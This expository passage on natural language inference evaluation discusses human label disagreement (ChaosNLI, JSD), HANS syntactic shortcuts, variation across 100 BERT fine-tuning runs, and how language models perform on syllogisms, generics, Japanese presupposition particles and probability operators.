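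D(p‖m) = Σ pₖ log₂(pₖ / mₖ),

JSD(p, q) = ½ D(p‖m) + ½ D(q‖m),

where k runs over the three labels and a label with zero probability adds nothing to the sum. With logarithms to base 2, as *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) notes in a study of emotion labels, the result lies between 0 and 1. Identical distributions give 0, and distributions with no label in common give 1.

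For the parachute pair, p is 50% entailment, 50% neutral and 0% contradiction. Suppose a model's q is 90%, 10% and 0%. The average of p and q, m, is then 70%, 30% and 0%. D(p‖m) is about 0.126 and D(q‖m) is about 0.168, so the JSD, which is their mean, is about 0.147. The table adds four other invented models.

| Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Scored against the gold label | JSD from people |
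|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0% | Right | 0.007 |
| 40% | 60% | 0% | Wrong | 0.007 |
| 90% | 10% | 0% | Right | 0.147 |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | Right | 0.311 |
| 0% | 0% | 100% | Wrong | 1.000 |

The first two models' answers are equally close to people's, but only the first is marked correct. The second model also scores no higher than the last, whose answer none of the 100 readers chose.

Nie and colleagues reported the square root of the JSD, which is also 0 for identical distributions. On the SNLI items, the closest model was 0.220 from the human distribution, and the second group of people was 0.061 from it. On the MNLI items, the second group was at 0.070 and the closest model, BERT-base, was at 0.306, slightly worse than the 0.302 from giving all three labels equal probability. BERT-base had the second-lowest accuracy on the new majority labels, so anyone choosing a model by accuracy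 would have passed over the one closest to people's answers.

### Disputed errors in large language models

Madaan and colleagues, who had found that NLI accuracy still separates large models from small ones, also read 40 of the MNLI examples that Llama 3.1 405B got wrong. They found some ambiguity or room for interpretation in every one. In one pair, the speaker says "you could annex Cuba but they wouldn't like that a bit", and the hypothesis is that annexing Cuba is a great idea. The gold label is "contradiction", but the model answered "neutral", as did 31 of the 100 people who labeled it for ChaosNLI. In another pair, the model's answer differed from MNLI's original label but matched the one chosen by 66 of the 100 people.

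Some answers scored as correct were just as open to dispute. One premise is "Sorry but that's how it is", and the hypothesis is that this is how things are and there are no apologies about it. The model's answer, "contradiction", was scored as correct, although 48 people chose entailment and only 40 chose contradiction. The three examples that Madaan and colleagues print are all from ChaosNLI, where disagreement is unusually common. If the rest of their sample of 40 also came from ChaosNLI, the sample would overstate how many of the model's errors on MNLI are open to dispute.

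They then rescored all six of their models on the ChaosNLI items, using the new majority labels:

| Model | MNLI, original labels | MNLI, new majority | SNLI, original labels | SNLI, new majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.5% | 51.0% | 55.3% | 55.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57.7% | 67.5% | 60.4% | 58.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 64.0% | 69.7% | 64.6% | 67.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 50.0% | 53.2% | 49.5% | 48.2% |
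| Mixtral 8x7B | 54.0% | 51.5% | 63.1% | 64.3% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 60.2% | 67.0% | 64.9% | 67.8% |

The mean of the six scores rose by about four points on the MNLI items and by less than one on the SNLI items. Better labels therefore recovered some of the lost accuracy, but even the largest Llama model stayed below 70% on both sets.

All six models were closer to the human distribution on MNLI than equal probabilities for every label would be, but much further from it than a second group of people was. Larger models were closer than smaller ones, and for the two models that the researchers trained themselves, the distance shrank steadily with more training text. Nie and colleagues had found no such benefit from size in the earlier generation of models. The newer study tested only base models, so the result may not hold for models trained to follow instructions.

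Combining several models does not remove the gap. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compares the votes of nine language models with 100 human labels for each of 1,000 ChaosNLI items. The total variation distance, which is the share of votes that would have to change to make the two distributions equal, averaged 0.19 on the third of items with the most human agreement and 0.35 on the third with the least. Some of the increase comes from the small panel, since nine people drawn at random from an evenly divided population would be about 0.14 away from an even split on average. The remaining gap fits the paper's explanation that the models tend to give the same answer where people disagree.

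### Telling mistakes from real disagreement

A distribution of human labels also contains mistakes, and a model should not get credit for reproducing them. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked four trained annotators to label 500 MNLI items from ChaosNLI and explain each label in a sentence. At least a month later, the annotators saw everybody's explanations without names and judged whether each one made sense. The researchers counted a label as an error if nobody who had chosen it still accepted their own explanation.

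In one item, the premise is that the price of newspaper preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the hypothesis is that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator had chosen entailment and another contradiction, but both later rejected their own reasons, leaving only "neutral". Across the dataset, the annotators withdrew 129 of 878 labels, or about 15%. The average number of labels per item fell from 1.76 to 1.50, so removing admitted mistakes left much of the disagreement in place.

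Vote counts alone are a poor guide to which labels are mistakes. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the labels by how few of ChaosNLI's 100 workers had chosen them, and separately by how few approving judgments they received from the other trained annotators. Average precision, which is higher when a ranking puts true errors near the top, was 32.5% for the vote counts and 46.5% for the judgments.

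Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025), in *EVADE*, tried to automate the procedure with four language models. The models gave reasons for almost every label, averaging between 2.87 and 3 of the three labels per item. Asking them to score the explanations and discarding the weak ones usually brought the remaining labels closer to ChaosNLI's distribution, though too strict a cutoff made the match worse. A model trained on data from which the errors found by language models had been removed predicted human distributions better than one trained on data without the errors found by people.

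Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, used the same 500 items to ask whether disagreement comes from difficult items or from lasting differences between annotators. In their statistical model of the second round, the variance due to the person judging an explanation was 1.16, compared with 0.94 for the item. Some pairs of annotators also accepted each other's reasoning more often than other pairs did. On ambiguous items, annotators were less likely to reject their own labels later. Chew and colleagues conclude that individual interpretations describe the data better than a single shared truth. That conclusion is tentative, because there were only four annotators and almost as much variation between items as between judges.

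### Phenomena that leave little room for disagreement

Supporters of diagnostic suites can reply that many of the phenomena the suites test have clear answers. In *Annotation Difficulties in Natural Language Inference*, Kalouli, Real and colleagues separate what is hard for models from what is hard for people. Their example is "The man walked the dog" and "The dog walked the man", which a model may confuse but a person will not. Readers might still hesitate between neutral and contradiction, as with the reports of the two boats, but they would not have to choose between those if the only labels were "entailed" and "not entailed".

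Careful instructions can also reduce disagreement. Kalouli and colleagues gave the same 100 pairs to three groups of three students. On pairs the researchers had classed in advance as clear-cut, the agreement score was 76.7 with detailed guidelines and 50.8 with almost none. On controversial pairs, it was 52.5 and 38.9. Even with detailed guidelines, students disagreed about questions such as whether everyone who makes a clay pot is an artist.

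People can disagree about an item's label even when it contains a logical word such as "not" or "every". In *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, Choi (2026) used a program to tag such words in the SNLI and MNLI items of ChaosNLI. Annotators disagreed slightly more on items whose hypotheses contained words that create downward or non-monotone contexts than on the rest. Tagging errors could account for most of this small difference, and the tagged features explained only about 3% to 5% of the variation between items. The items had already been selected for low agreement, however, and the disagreement may be unrelated to the tagged word. A test suite that changes only "some" to "every" can avoid many of these unrelated disagreements.

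The reply is weaker when an inference depends on what a speaker implies. "Some students came" often suggests that not all of them did, but the speaker can add "In fact, all came" without contradiction. Linguists call such a suggestion an implicature. One reader may accept it, while another accepts only what the words guarantee. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (Jiang and de Marneffe, 2022) lists implicature among ten sources of disagreement, along with loosely related words and inferences that are only probable.

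A single correct label also fails for some presuppositions, which are things a sentence takes for granted. "She realised that he had left" presupposes that he had left. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that readers disagreed over whether "confess that" also presupposes what follows it, and over whether swatting something has to be forceful. Both examples came from the Diverse NLI Collection, which sorts items by phenomenon, so that sorting had not prevented disagreement about their labels.

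Isolating a phenomenon can make disagreement more visible. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) describes an attempt to build a dataset around phrases such as "began the book", where the reader must supply an activity such as reading or writing. The annotators disagreed because some had difficulty imagining alternative situations. The paper suggests letting annotators discuss what they imagined, which might bring them to a consensus. When a sentence does have two readings, a test suite can record both, as FraCaS did with answers such as "Yes, on one reading".

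## Do models with the same accuracy handle grammar the same way?

The invented Models X and Y both scored 87.0%, although one of them got almost every item wrong when the subject and object were swapped. Researchers have found real models that differ nearly as much. In the best-known experiment, 100 copies of BERT scored within 1.2 percentage points of each other on MNLI, but their accuracy on items with swapped subjects and objects ranged from 0% to 66%.

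### HANS and its three shortcuts

The experiment used HANS, the set of 30,000 template-generated pairs that Madaan and colleagues later ran on large language models. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built it to find out whether models trained on MNLI rely on three shortcuts:

| Shortcut | Answer "entailment" if the hypothesis | Premise on which it fails | Hypothesis |
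|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | uses only words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence | is an unbroken run of words from the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Constituent | is a complete phrase or clause of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

All three shortcuts work well on MNLI. In its training set, 2,158 pairs fit the lexical overlap shortcut and only 261 contradict it. Those 261 are weak evidence against the shortcut, because in 133 of them the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can learn to label such pairs as contradictions and still use the shortcut for all the others.

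The 261 pairs make up less than 0.07% of the training set. If they are equally rare in MNLI's development set, only six or seven of its 9,815 pairs contradict the shortcut. A model could get all of them wrong and lose less than a tenth of a percentage point in accuracy.

For each shortcut, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates that produce entailed pairs, where the shortcut gives the right answer, and five that produce non-entailed pairs, where it gives the wrong answer. This gave 30 subcases with 1,000 pairs each. They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in either order, so a model cannot reject a hypothesis just because it describes something odd. They used only two labels, "entailment" and "non-entailment", because the distinction between neutral and contradictory pairs was often unclear.

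They tested BERT and three other models, all trained on MNLI. DAM ignores word order, ESIM reads the words in sequence, and SPINN also receives a diagram of each sentence's grammar. All four scored at least 93% on the entailed pairs for every shortcut. The last three columns give their accuracy on the non-entailed pairs, where guessing would score 50%.

| Model | MNLI | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
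|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 72% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

A program that always answered "entailment" would do almost the same. DAM reached 72% on MNLI even though it cannot distinguish "The doctor visited the lawyer" from "The lawyer visited the doctor".

People find HANS harder than MNLI, but they make different mistakes from the models. On HANS, crowd workers averaged 76% accuracy and three linguists averaged 97%. The crowd workers did about equally well on entailed and non-entailed pairs, so they were probably not using the shortcuts.

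BERT seemed to have the grammatical information it needed. Yoav Goldberg had found that the same pretrained model was good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues therefore suspected that training on MNLI had done too little to make BERT use this information. When they added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, BERT's accuracy rose to about 100% on all six groups of HANS items. Its MNLI accuracy rose only slightly, from 84.1% to 84.4%.

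Memorised templates explain only part of this improvement. BERT still got the swapped pairs right when the researchers left that subcase out of the added data. But when they left out entailed passives, BERT scored 0% on them, probably because the added data still contained non-entailed passives and BERT had learned to label every passive as non-entailed.

Far fewer examples can be enough. In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (2020), adding at most 1,215 examples raised BERT's accuracy on sentence pairs with overlapping words but no entailment from 28% to 73%, while its MNLI accuracy stayed at 84%.

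### One hundred copies of BERT

Those models differed in their training data. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, asked whether models with the same training data would also differ. They fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the classifier, the small final layer that turns BERT's output into a label.

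On MNLI's development set, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The copies also tended to get the same items right. Of the 9,815 items, all 100 copies got 6,526 right and all 100 got 526 wrong. On average, two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the items, whereas two models with 84% accuracy and unrelated errors would agree on at most 73%. Even so, an average pair of copies disagreed on about 680 items, while the numbers of correct answers for any two copies differed by at most about 120.

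Some of the 526 items have doubtful labels. In one, the premise is that the speaker expected working on Liddy's campaign to be better than working on Bob's, and the hypothesis is that the speaker expected to like Liddy's best. MNLI's label is neutral, but Llama 3.1 405B and most of the ChaosNLI annotators chose entailment.

On HANS, some subcases varied enormously and others hardly at all. The table shows seven of the non-entailed subcases:

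| Premise | Hypothesis | Lowest copy | Highest copy | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| The tourist by the manager saw the artists. | The artists saw the manager. | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| The actors saw the author who the judge advised. | The author saw the judge. | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| The doctors saw the athlete and the judge. | The athlete saw the judge. | 12% | 72% | 45% |
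| Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor. | The senators ran. | 14% | 70% | 41% |
| The student was stopped by the doctor. | The student stopped the doctor. | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| The judges resigned, or the athletes saw the author. | The athletes saw the author. | 0% | 3% | 0% |

Every copy scored at least 93% on the entailed pairs for each shortcut. Every copy also failed on passives, on sentences with "or", and on confusing sentences such as "The senators paid in the office danced". For these subcases, models with the same accuracy handled grammar the same way.

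No copy handled swapped subjects and objects reliably, since the highest accuracy, 66%, is only modestly above chance. But the best copies were not simply guessing, because guessing would also have given wrong answers on about half of the entailed pairs.

The BERT model in the original HANS study scored 0% on swapped pairs in a single run, and another run with the same data might have scored 66%. One run is therefore not enough to establish what BERT's design can or cannot learn, which is also a problem for diagnostic suites.

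### Why training ends in different places

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights in small steps to reduce its loss, a measure of how far its predictions are from the training labels. Training tends to settle at a local minimum, where no small change reduces the loss further. McCoy and colleagues suggested that MNLI has many local minima with about the same loss, so small differences in the starting weights or the order of examples decide which one a copy of the model reaches. A model that uses the shortcuts can have almost the same loss as one that doesn't, because so few MNLI pairs contradict them.

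Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, examined the same 100 copies to see whether they lay in separate regions. They took the weights of two copies, θ_A and θ_B, and mixed them in different proportions:

θ(α) = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B, with α between 0 and 1.

If the mixed models have a low loss on MNLI for every α, the two copies lie in the same low region, or basin. If the loss rises in between, a barrier separates them. The height of the barrier is the largest value of

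L(θ(α)) − [αL(θ_A) + (1 − α)L(θ_B)],

where L is the loss. Juneja and colleagues grouped the copies by the highest barrier on any stretch of the line between them.

The copies fell into two clusters. The larger one averaged 84.4% on MNLI and 30.1% on non-entailed overlap pairs. The 12 copies in the smaller one averaged 83.9% and 9.6%. Juneja and colleagues concluded that the smaller cluster treats a sentence more like an unordered collection of words, while the larger one uses the sentence's structure.

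Neither cluster is better at everything, although the 12 copies in the smaller one also score half a point lower on MNLI. Juneja and colleagues considered whether these copies are just slightly worse models, and pointed out that all 12 were at least 1.3 standard deviations below the larger cluster's average on the overlap pairs, but only at least 1.0 below it on MNLI. However, the cluster averages differ more on MNLI (2.5 standard deviations) than on the overlap pairs (1.9). Better evidence is that copies with high scores on non-entailed constituent pairs tended to be in the smaller cluster, since a model that ignores structure would not be expected to use a shortcut based on it.

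Cluster membership also explains only about 30% of the variance in the copies' scores on the overlap pairs, an estimate based on the clusters' averages and spreads.

Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, looked for the difference inside the models. They took the ten best and ten worst copies on the overlap pairs and joined the early layers of one copy to the later layers of another. Any two copies could be joined at an early layer with almost no loss of MNLI accuracy. When the join came after about three quarters of the layers, accuracy fell significantly if a good copy was joined to a bad one, but not if both were of the same kind. The copies therefore seem to process sentences similarly until the last few layers. This comparison needed only MNLI sentences, although the researchers had used HANS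 to choose the copies. Leaving out the 80 copies in the middle may also have made the two kinds look more distinct than they are.

Internal differences do not always affect behaviour. In *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), versions of the small language model Pythia-14M with different random starting weights learned to handle ambiguous words in much the same way, but the components most involved were in different layers.

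### How common such differences are

The 100 copies prove that MNLI accuracy does not always determine how a model handles a grammatical construction, but they do not show how often it fails to. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen had deliberately chosen constructions that MNLI hardly tests, and the copies' results barely varied on many of the subcases. All the copies also started from one pretrained model, released in 2018. Juneja and colleagues found that RoBERTa, which has the same design as BERT but longer pretraining, did much better on the overlap pairs, and that its copies did not form clear clusters.

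*From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) gives a broader estimate of the variation between runs by comparing language models from three training runs on 34 grammatical phenomena in 96 configurations. A model is correct when it gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a similar ungrammatical one. The researchers converted accuracy to a score from 0 to 1 that makes differences near chance count for less. The median gap between the best and worst runs was 0.020, and 90% of the gaps were no larger than 0.160. Large gaps tended to occur on phenomena with lower accuracy. Three runs will usually show a smaller range than 100 runs would, so these figures understate how far apart two runs could be.

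Larger models may vary less. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word probabilities of separately trained models. Larger models became more alike late in training, while smaller ones never did. The models also agreed sooner and more reliably on function words, such as "by" and "who", than on content words. But models that agree after pretraining may still differ after fine-tuning, as the 100 copies of BERT did despite starting with identical pretrained weights.

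Fine-tuning can even make the overall score unstable. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated the same fine-tuning with different starting weights for the added parameters and a different order of examples. Scores varied between runs by roughly twice the benchmark's usual margin of error, which was 3.4 percentage points either way for 1,000 items. With that much variation, a single run is not enough even to rank two training methods by their total score.

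Researchers still find large differences between runs of BERT. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT averaged 9.5% on non-entailed overlap pairs over three ordinary runs, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points. One method for discouraging shortcuts raised the average to 54.3% but also raised the standard deviation to 18.9 points.

### Later models on HANS

The results for the 100 copies are dated, since BERT is far weaker than current models. Making models larger did not by itself remove the problem at first. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports that a model with 530 billion parameters scored 51.6% on HANS without worked examples in the prompt and 73.2% with several.

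Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, gave ten large models eight MNLI examples in the prompt and then 600 HANS items, half of them entailed. The table shows five of the models:

| Model | Entailed | Non-entailed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-001) | 56% | 82% | 69.0% |
| Flan-PaLM | 100% | 39% | 69.5% |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-002) | 72% | 91% | 81.5% |
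| Llama 2 | 94% | 68% | 81.0% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 97% | 64% | 80.5% |

The last three models have almost the same average score, but GPT-4 made most of its errors by accepting hypotheses that did not follow, while this version of GPT-3.5 more often rejected ones that did. Reporting only the average can hide this difference, even on a test designed to expose shortcuts.

Asking the models to reason in writing before answering often lowered their accuracy. On non-entailed items, GPT-4 fell from 64% to 58%, and code-davinci-002, another GPT-3.5 model, fell from 81% to 59%. The models date from 2023 or earlier, and the result depends on the particular prompts Mueller and colleagues wrote.

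The larger Llama 3.1 models did better on HANS than the smaller ones, but Madaan and colleagues reported only total accuracy. For the 70-billion-parameter model they trained themselves, Kendall's τ between accuracy and training progress was 0.77 for MNLI and 0.57 for HANS. A τ of 1 would mean that accuracy never fell during training.

MNLI and HANS scores can also change separately in models larger than BERT. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on MNLI and then on more MNLI-like pairs. Once the model was good at MNLI, further training hardly changed its MNLI accuracy but noticeably changed its HANS accuracy in some settings. The HANS changes had no consistent direction, so the extra training did not reliably strengthen or weaken the shortcuts.

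Small models still struggle with HANS. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters scored 52.3%, close to chance. Strengthening the signals from a few components that help the model link separated parts of a sentence raised the score to 54.9%. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) reports improvements for LLaMA and Qwen models fine-tuned on a small part of MNLI with an added hint about the task. The models improved mostly on non-entailed items, which suggests that ordinary fine-tuning had left the shortcuts in place. None of these studies compared many runs of a large model on each of the 30 subcases, so they cannot show whether the wide variation found in BERT persists in such models.

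## Do larger language models still have uneven results across phenomena?

Language models still had uneven results across phenomena in the first half of 2026 and later, although some old gaps have nearly closed. GPT-5 makes almost no mistakes on syllogisms, and the best models of 2024 already handled most simple negation correctly. But GPT-5.2 gets only 41.5% of inferences with Japanese particles right when they depend on presupposition, compared with about 95% of the others. Larger models usually score higher overall, but they don't improve equally on every phenomenon, and they do worse than smaller models on a few. There appear to be no published results by phenomenon for the strongest models of late 2026.

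### Syllogisms and generics

A syllogism draws a conclusion from two premises, as in "All Greeks are humans, all humans are mortal, so all Greeks are mortal". Each statement takes one of four forms ("all", "some", "no" or "some are not"), and the terms in the premises can be arranged in four ways, which makes 256 types. In *An AI Monkey Gets Grapes for Sure*, Dong, Liò and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 all 256 types in four wordings. They asked it to decide whether the three statements could be true together and, if so, to draw them as overlapping circles.

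GPT-5 correctly judged 99.6% of the syllogisms with ordinary words, 99.6% with nonsense compounds such as "Greeks_Mountain", 98.0% with single letters and 100% with long random strings. It can therefore hardly have relied on knowledge of what the ordinary words refer to. The smaller GPT-5-nano scored between 96.5% and 98.4%. Dong and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which language models scored around 75% on syllogisms.

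The diagrams were less accurate than the decisions. With the random strings, GPT-5 made every decision correctly but drew 25 of the 256 diagrams wrongly. Dong and colleagues treat this as a sign that its decisions are unreliable. But drawing circles is a separate skill, and a model could reach the right decision without it.

Generics are statements, such as "Birds fly", that allow exceptions. From "Birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird", one can reasonably infer that Tweety flies, until one learns that Tweety is a penguin. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 28 models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, on 20 patterns of such reasoning. They based the overall score on 15 patterns whose correct answers are uncontroversial. The questions for these were yes-or-no, so guessing would score 50%. Some versions used invented words such as "zarpies"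 so that models could not answer from memory.

Seven models scored above 90%, led by Claude 3 Opus with 96.5%. They generally did well on the patterns with negation too. In one such pattern, adults have driving licences and Mary does not, so it is reasonable to infer that Mary is not an adult. But Claude 3 Opus did worse on a pattern about one block being out of place, and an early version of GPT-4 Turbo fell below chance when two generics conflicted, as when Quakers are pacifists, Republicans are not, and Nixon is both. Among models below 90%, results on negation varied widely. Gemini 1.5 Flash, with 87.9% overall, did well on some of these patterns and poorly on others.

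High scores on reasonable inferences did not mean that the models understood generics. Kirkpatrick and Sterken also asked whether the same conclusions followed *deductively*. From "Cats are cute" and "Chuck is a cat", it does not follow deductively that Chuck is cute, because he may be an exception. On this pattern, the 28 models averaged 80.5% on the question about reasonable inference and 25.1% on the one about deduction. Models that did better on one question tended to do worse on the other (correlation −0.68). Many apparently treated "cats" as "all cats", or simply tended to answer yes.

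### Presupposition in Japanese

"Taro also came" presupposes that somebody other than Taro came. The presupposition remains even when the rest of the sentence is in doubt. For example, "Taro might have come too" leaves open whether Taro came, but still presupposes that somebody else did.

In Japanese, a particle attached to the name carries this meaning. Mikami and Yanaka (2026), in *Analyzing Large Language Models on Japanese Focus Particle Inference*, built FoNLI, a dataset of 5,737 NLI items covering 18 such particles. They started with items written by semantics experts, added missing patterns, and used GPT-5.1 to produce variants with different content words. Three native speakers with no training in linguistics then labelled two variants of each pattern. The researchers kept a pattern only if a majority of the speakers chose the intended label for at least one variant.

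GPT-5.2 had the highest overall accuracy of the seven models tested. The table shows its results when the prompt included no worked examples. The score for items without presupposition can be calculated from the other two totals.

| Items | Number | GPT-5.2's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5,737 | 85.1% |
| Not requiring presupposition | 4,680 | about 95% |
| Requiring presupposition | 1,057 | 41.5% |
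| – with *dake* ("only") | 47 | 83.0% |
| – with *shika* ("only") | 83 | 54.2% |
| – with *mo* ("also") | 168 | 47.0% |
| – with *made* ("even") | 148 | 44.9% |
| – with *sura* ("even") | 160 | 40.3% |
| – with *nado* ("such as") | 116 | 37.5% |
| – with *toka* ("such as") | 119 | 33.7% |
| – with *sae* ("even") | 168 | 28.3% |

Some of the low scores may reflect doubtful labels. Linguists disagree about whether *sae* carries a presupposition that somebody else did the same thing. They agree about *mo*, but GPT-5.2 still got more than half of those items wrong. In a separate test, Mikami and Yanaka turned 45 items with *mo* into ordinary questions, such as whether anybody else submitted a report, given that Taro also submitted one. GPT-5.2 got only 8.9% right, while Llama 3.1 70B got 84.4%. An existing model can therefore answer most of these questions, and GPT-5.2's trouble with them does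 not come only from the NLI labels.

Larger models did not do better on presupposition. Llama 3.1 scored 53.6% with 8 billion parameters and 37.6% with 70 billion, though the smaller model scored higher partly because it answered yes to most items of every kind. Swallow, a version of Llama with further training on Japanese, fell from 59.5% to 25.7% between the same two sizes. However, larger models usually distinguished "Only Taro came" from "Taro did not come" in Japanese, which smaller models often failed to do. The two sentences can look almost the same because "Only Taro came" can be written with *shika* and a negative verb.

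Adding one worked example of the same pattern as the test item raised the larger Swallow model's overall accuracy from 70.3% to 97.6%. But the example also always had the same label as the test item, so the model could have copied the answer. When the prompt had one example of each label, Swallow scored 81.5%, and GPT-5.2 stayed at about 85%.

Mikami and Yanaka also measured the confidence of four of the open models, but not of GPT-5.2, using the probability that each model gave to its chosen label. The models were usually less confident when they were wrong. The exceptions were presupposition and misleadingly similar sentences, which together made up more than 90% of the errors that the larger Swallow model and the Japanese model LLM-jp-4-8B made with over 95% confidence. A user could not have relied on low confidence to spot these mistakes.

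### "Probably", "might" and "must"

"Savir must be at the party" implies that he is probably there, but "Savir might be at the party" does not. Even if Savir and Ashwin will each probably come, it does not follow that both probably will. For example, two independent events with a 60% chance each have only a 36% chance of happening together.

In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) generated 14,320 English prompts from 13 patterns like these, ten valid and three invalid. They tested 29 models, switching off step-by-step reasoning where they could. For each pattern, they asked both plain questions ("Is it true that…?") and negated ones ("Is it false that…?"), which have opposite correct answers.

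Because many models favoured either yes or no, Hasan and colleagues introduced a measure called the competence floor:

floor = min(accuracy on yes-items, accuracy on no-items).

Each of the two accuracies is the mean of the accuracies on two groups of questions. The yes-items are plain questions about valid inferences and negated questions about invalid ones, and the no-items are the other two combinations. A model that always gives the same answer has a floor of 0, and one that answers yes or no at random has a floor of about 50%.

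The smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters) had an overall accuracy of 54.8%. It scored 99.7% and 87.8% on the two groups of yes-items, but only 16.0% and 3.0% on the two groups of no-items. Its floor, the mean of those last two scores, was 9.5%. Only nine of the 29 models had a floor above 50%, and the highest was 67.5%, for Gemma 4 31B.

This kind of bias can also distort a phenomenon profile. The small Qwen3 model scored about 100% on inferring "Savir will probably come" from "Savir and Ashwin will probably come", and 0% on rejecting the reverse inference, which is invalid. A profile would show success on one phenomenon and failure on another, although the model just answered yes to both.

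The strongest models' lowest scores should be read with more caution, because the correct answers to many of the negated questions are disputable. Someone who asks "Does it not follow that Savir will probably come?" often expects "yes" to mean that it does follow, but the benchmark counts "yes" as wrong if the inference is valid. Hasan and colleagues discuss this ambiguity and report that replacing "incorrect" or "invalid" in a question with "not correct" or "not valid" lowered Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy from 78.1% to 20.8%.

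The question form "Is it false that…?" has a different problem. The premise that Savir might come leaves open whether he probably will, but the correct answer in the benchmark to "Is it false that Savir will probably come?" is yes. In NLI terms, a neutral pair is counted as a contradiction. The last column of the table avoids both problems by using only plain questions and taking the lower of a model's accuracies on valid and invalid inferences.

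| Model | Overall accuracy | Competence floor | Floor on plain questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 81.8% | 67.5% | 97.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.6% | 57.0% | 87.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.1% | 64.2% | 64.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 65.6% | 45.5% | 67.1% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 54.8% | 9.5% | 3.0% |

On plain questions, Gemma 4 31B has almost no weakness left, and Opus 4.7 has a moderate one. Sonnet 4.6 is still uneven. It accepted 99.4% of the valid inferences but rejected only 64.8% of the invalid ones. It almost always answered correctly that two people who will each probably attend an event may not both attend, but it often got the same point wrong when the premises were about one person doing two things. Leaving out the negated questions raises the number of models with a floor above chance only from nine to ten of the 29, so those questions do not explain the weaker models' bias.

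The floor does tend to rise with size:

| Family | Smallest model | Floor | Largest model | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 0.6B | 9.5% | 32B | 59.4% |
| Gemma 3 | 270M | 41.3% | 27B | 59.1% |
| Gemma 4 | E2B | 23.3% | 31B | 67.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7B | 0.1% | 32B | 21.8% |

The lowest score does not always rise steadily with model size. Gemma 3's fell to 13.3% at 1 billion parameters before recovering at larger sizes. Larger DeepSeek-R1 models were also more biased toward answering yes than the smallest one, which often gave no usable answer.

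### Reasoning effort

Hasan and colleagues mostly tested immediate answers, but users can have recent models reason at length first. More reasoning does not necessarily even out the results. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on the same logical questions in several wordings, with and without a high reasoning setting. The model's accuracy on quantifier questions fell from 98.0% without the setting to 52.4% with it.

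GPT-5.4's overall accuracy fell much less, from 98.9% to 92.9%. The study's measure of consistency across wordings stayed at 86.6%. Reasoning made the model more consistent on the other questions, but its failure on quantifiers happened to cancel that gain in the total. Without the quantifier questions, consistency rose from 85.7% to 97.7%.

GPT-5.4 answered "Cannot be determined" in all 119 of its quantifier errors. This looks more like a single change in how strictly it interpreted the questions than a general loss of ability with "all" and "some".

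Models from mid-2026 also show large gaps in formal logic. *Same Formulas, Different Semantics* (2026) tests modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility, by pairing questions about the same formula under different rules. In 400 pairs, the rules differ on which possible situations are reachable from one another (the frame), and in another 400 they differ on which individuals exist in each situation (the domain). The table shows how many pairs each model got entirely right.

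| Model | Frame pairs | Domain pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 73 of 400 | 233 of 400 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 124 of 400 | 379 of 400 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 284 of 400 | 349 of 400 |

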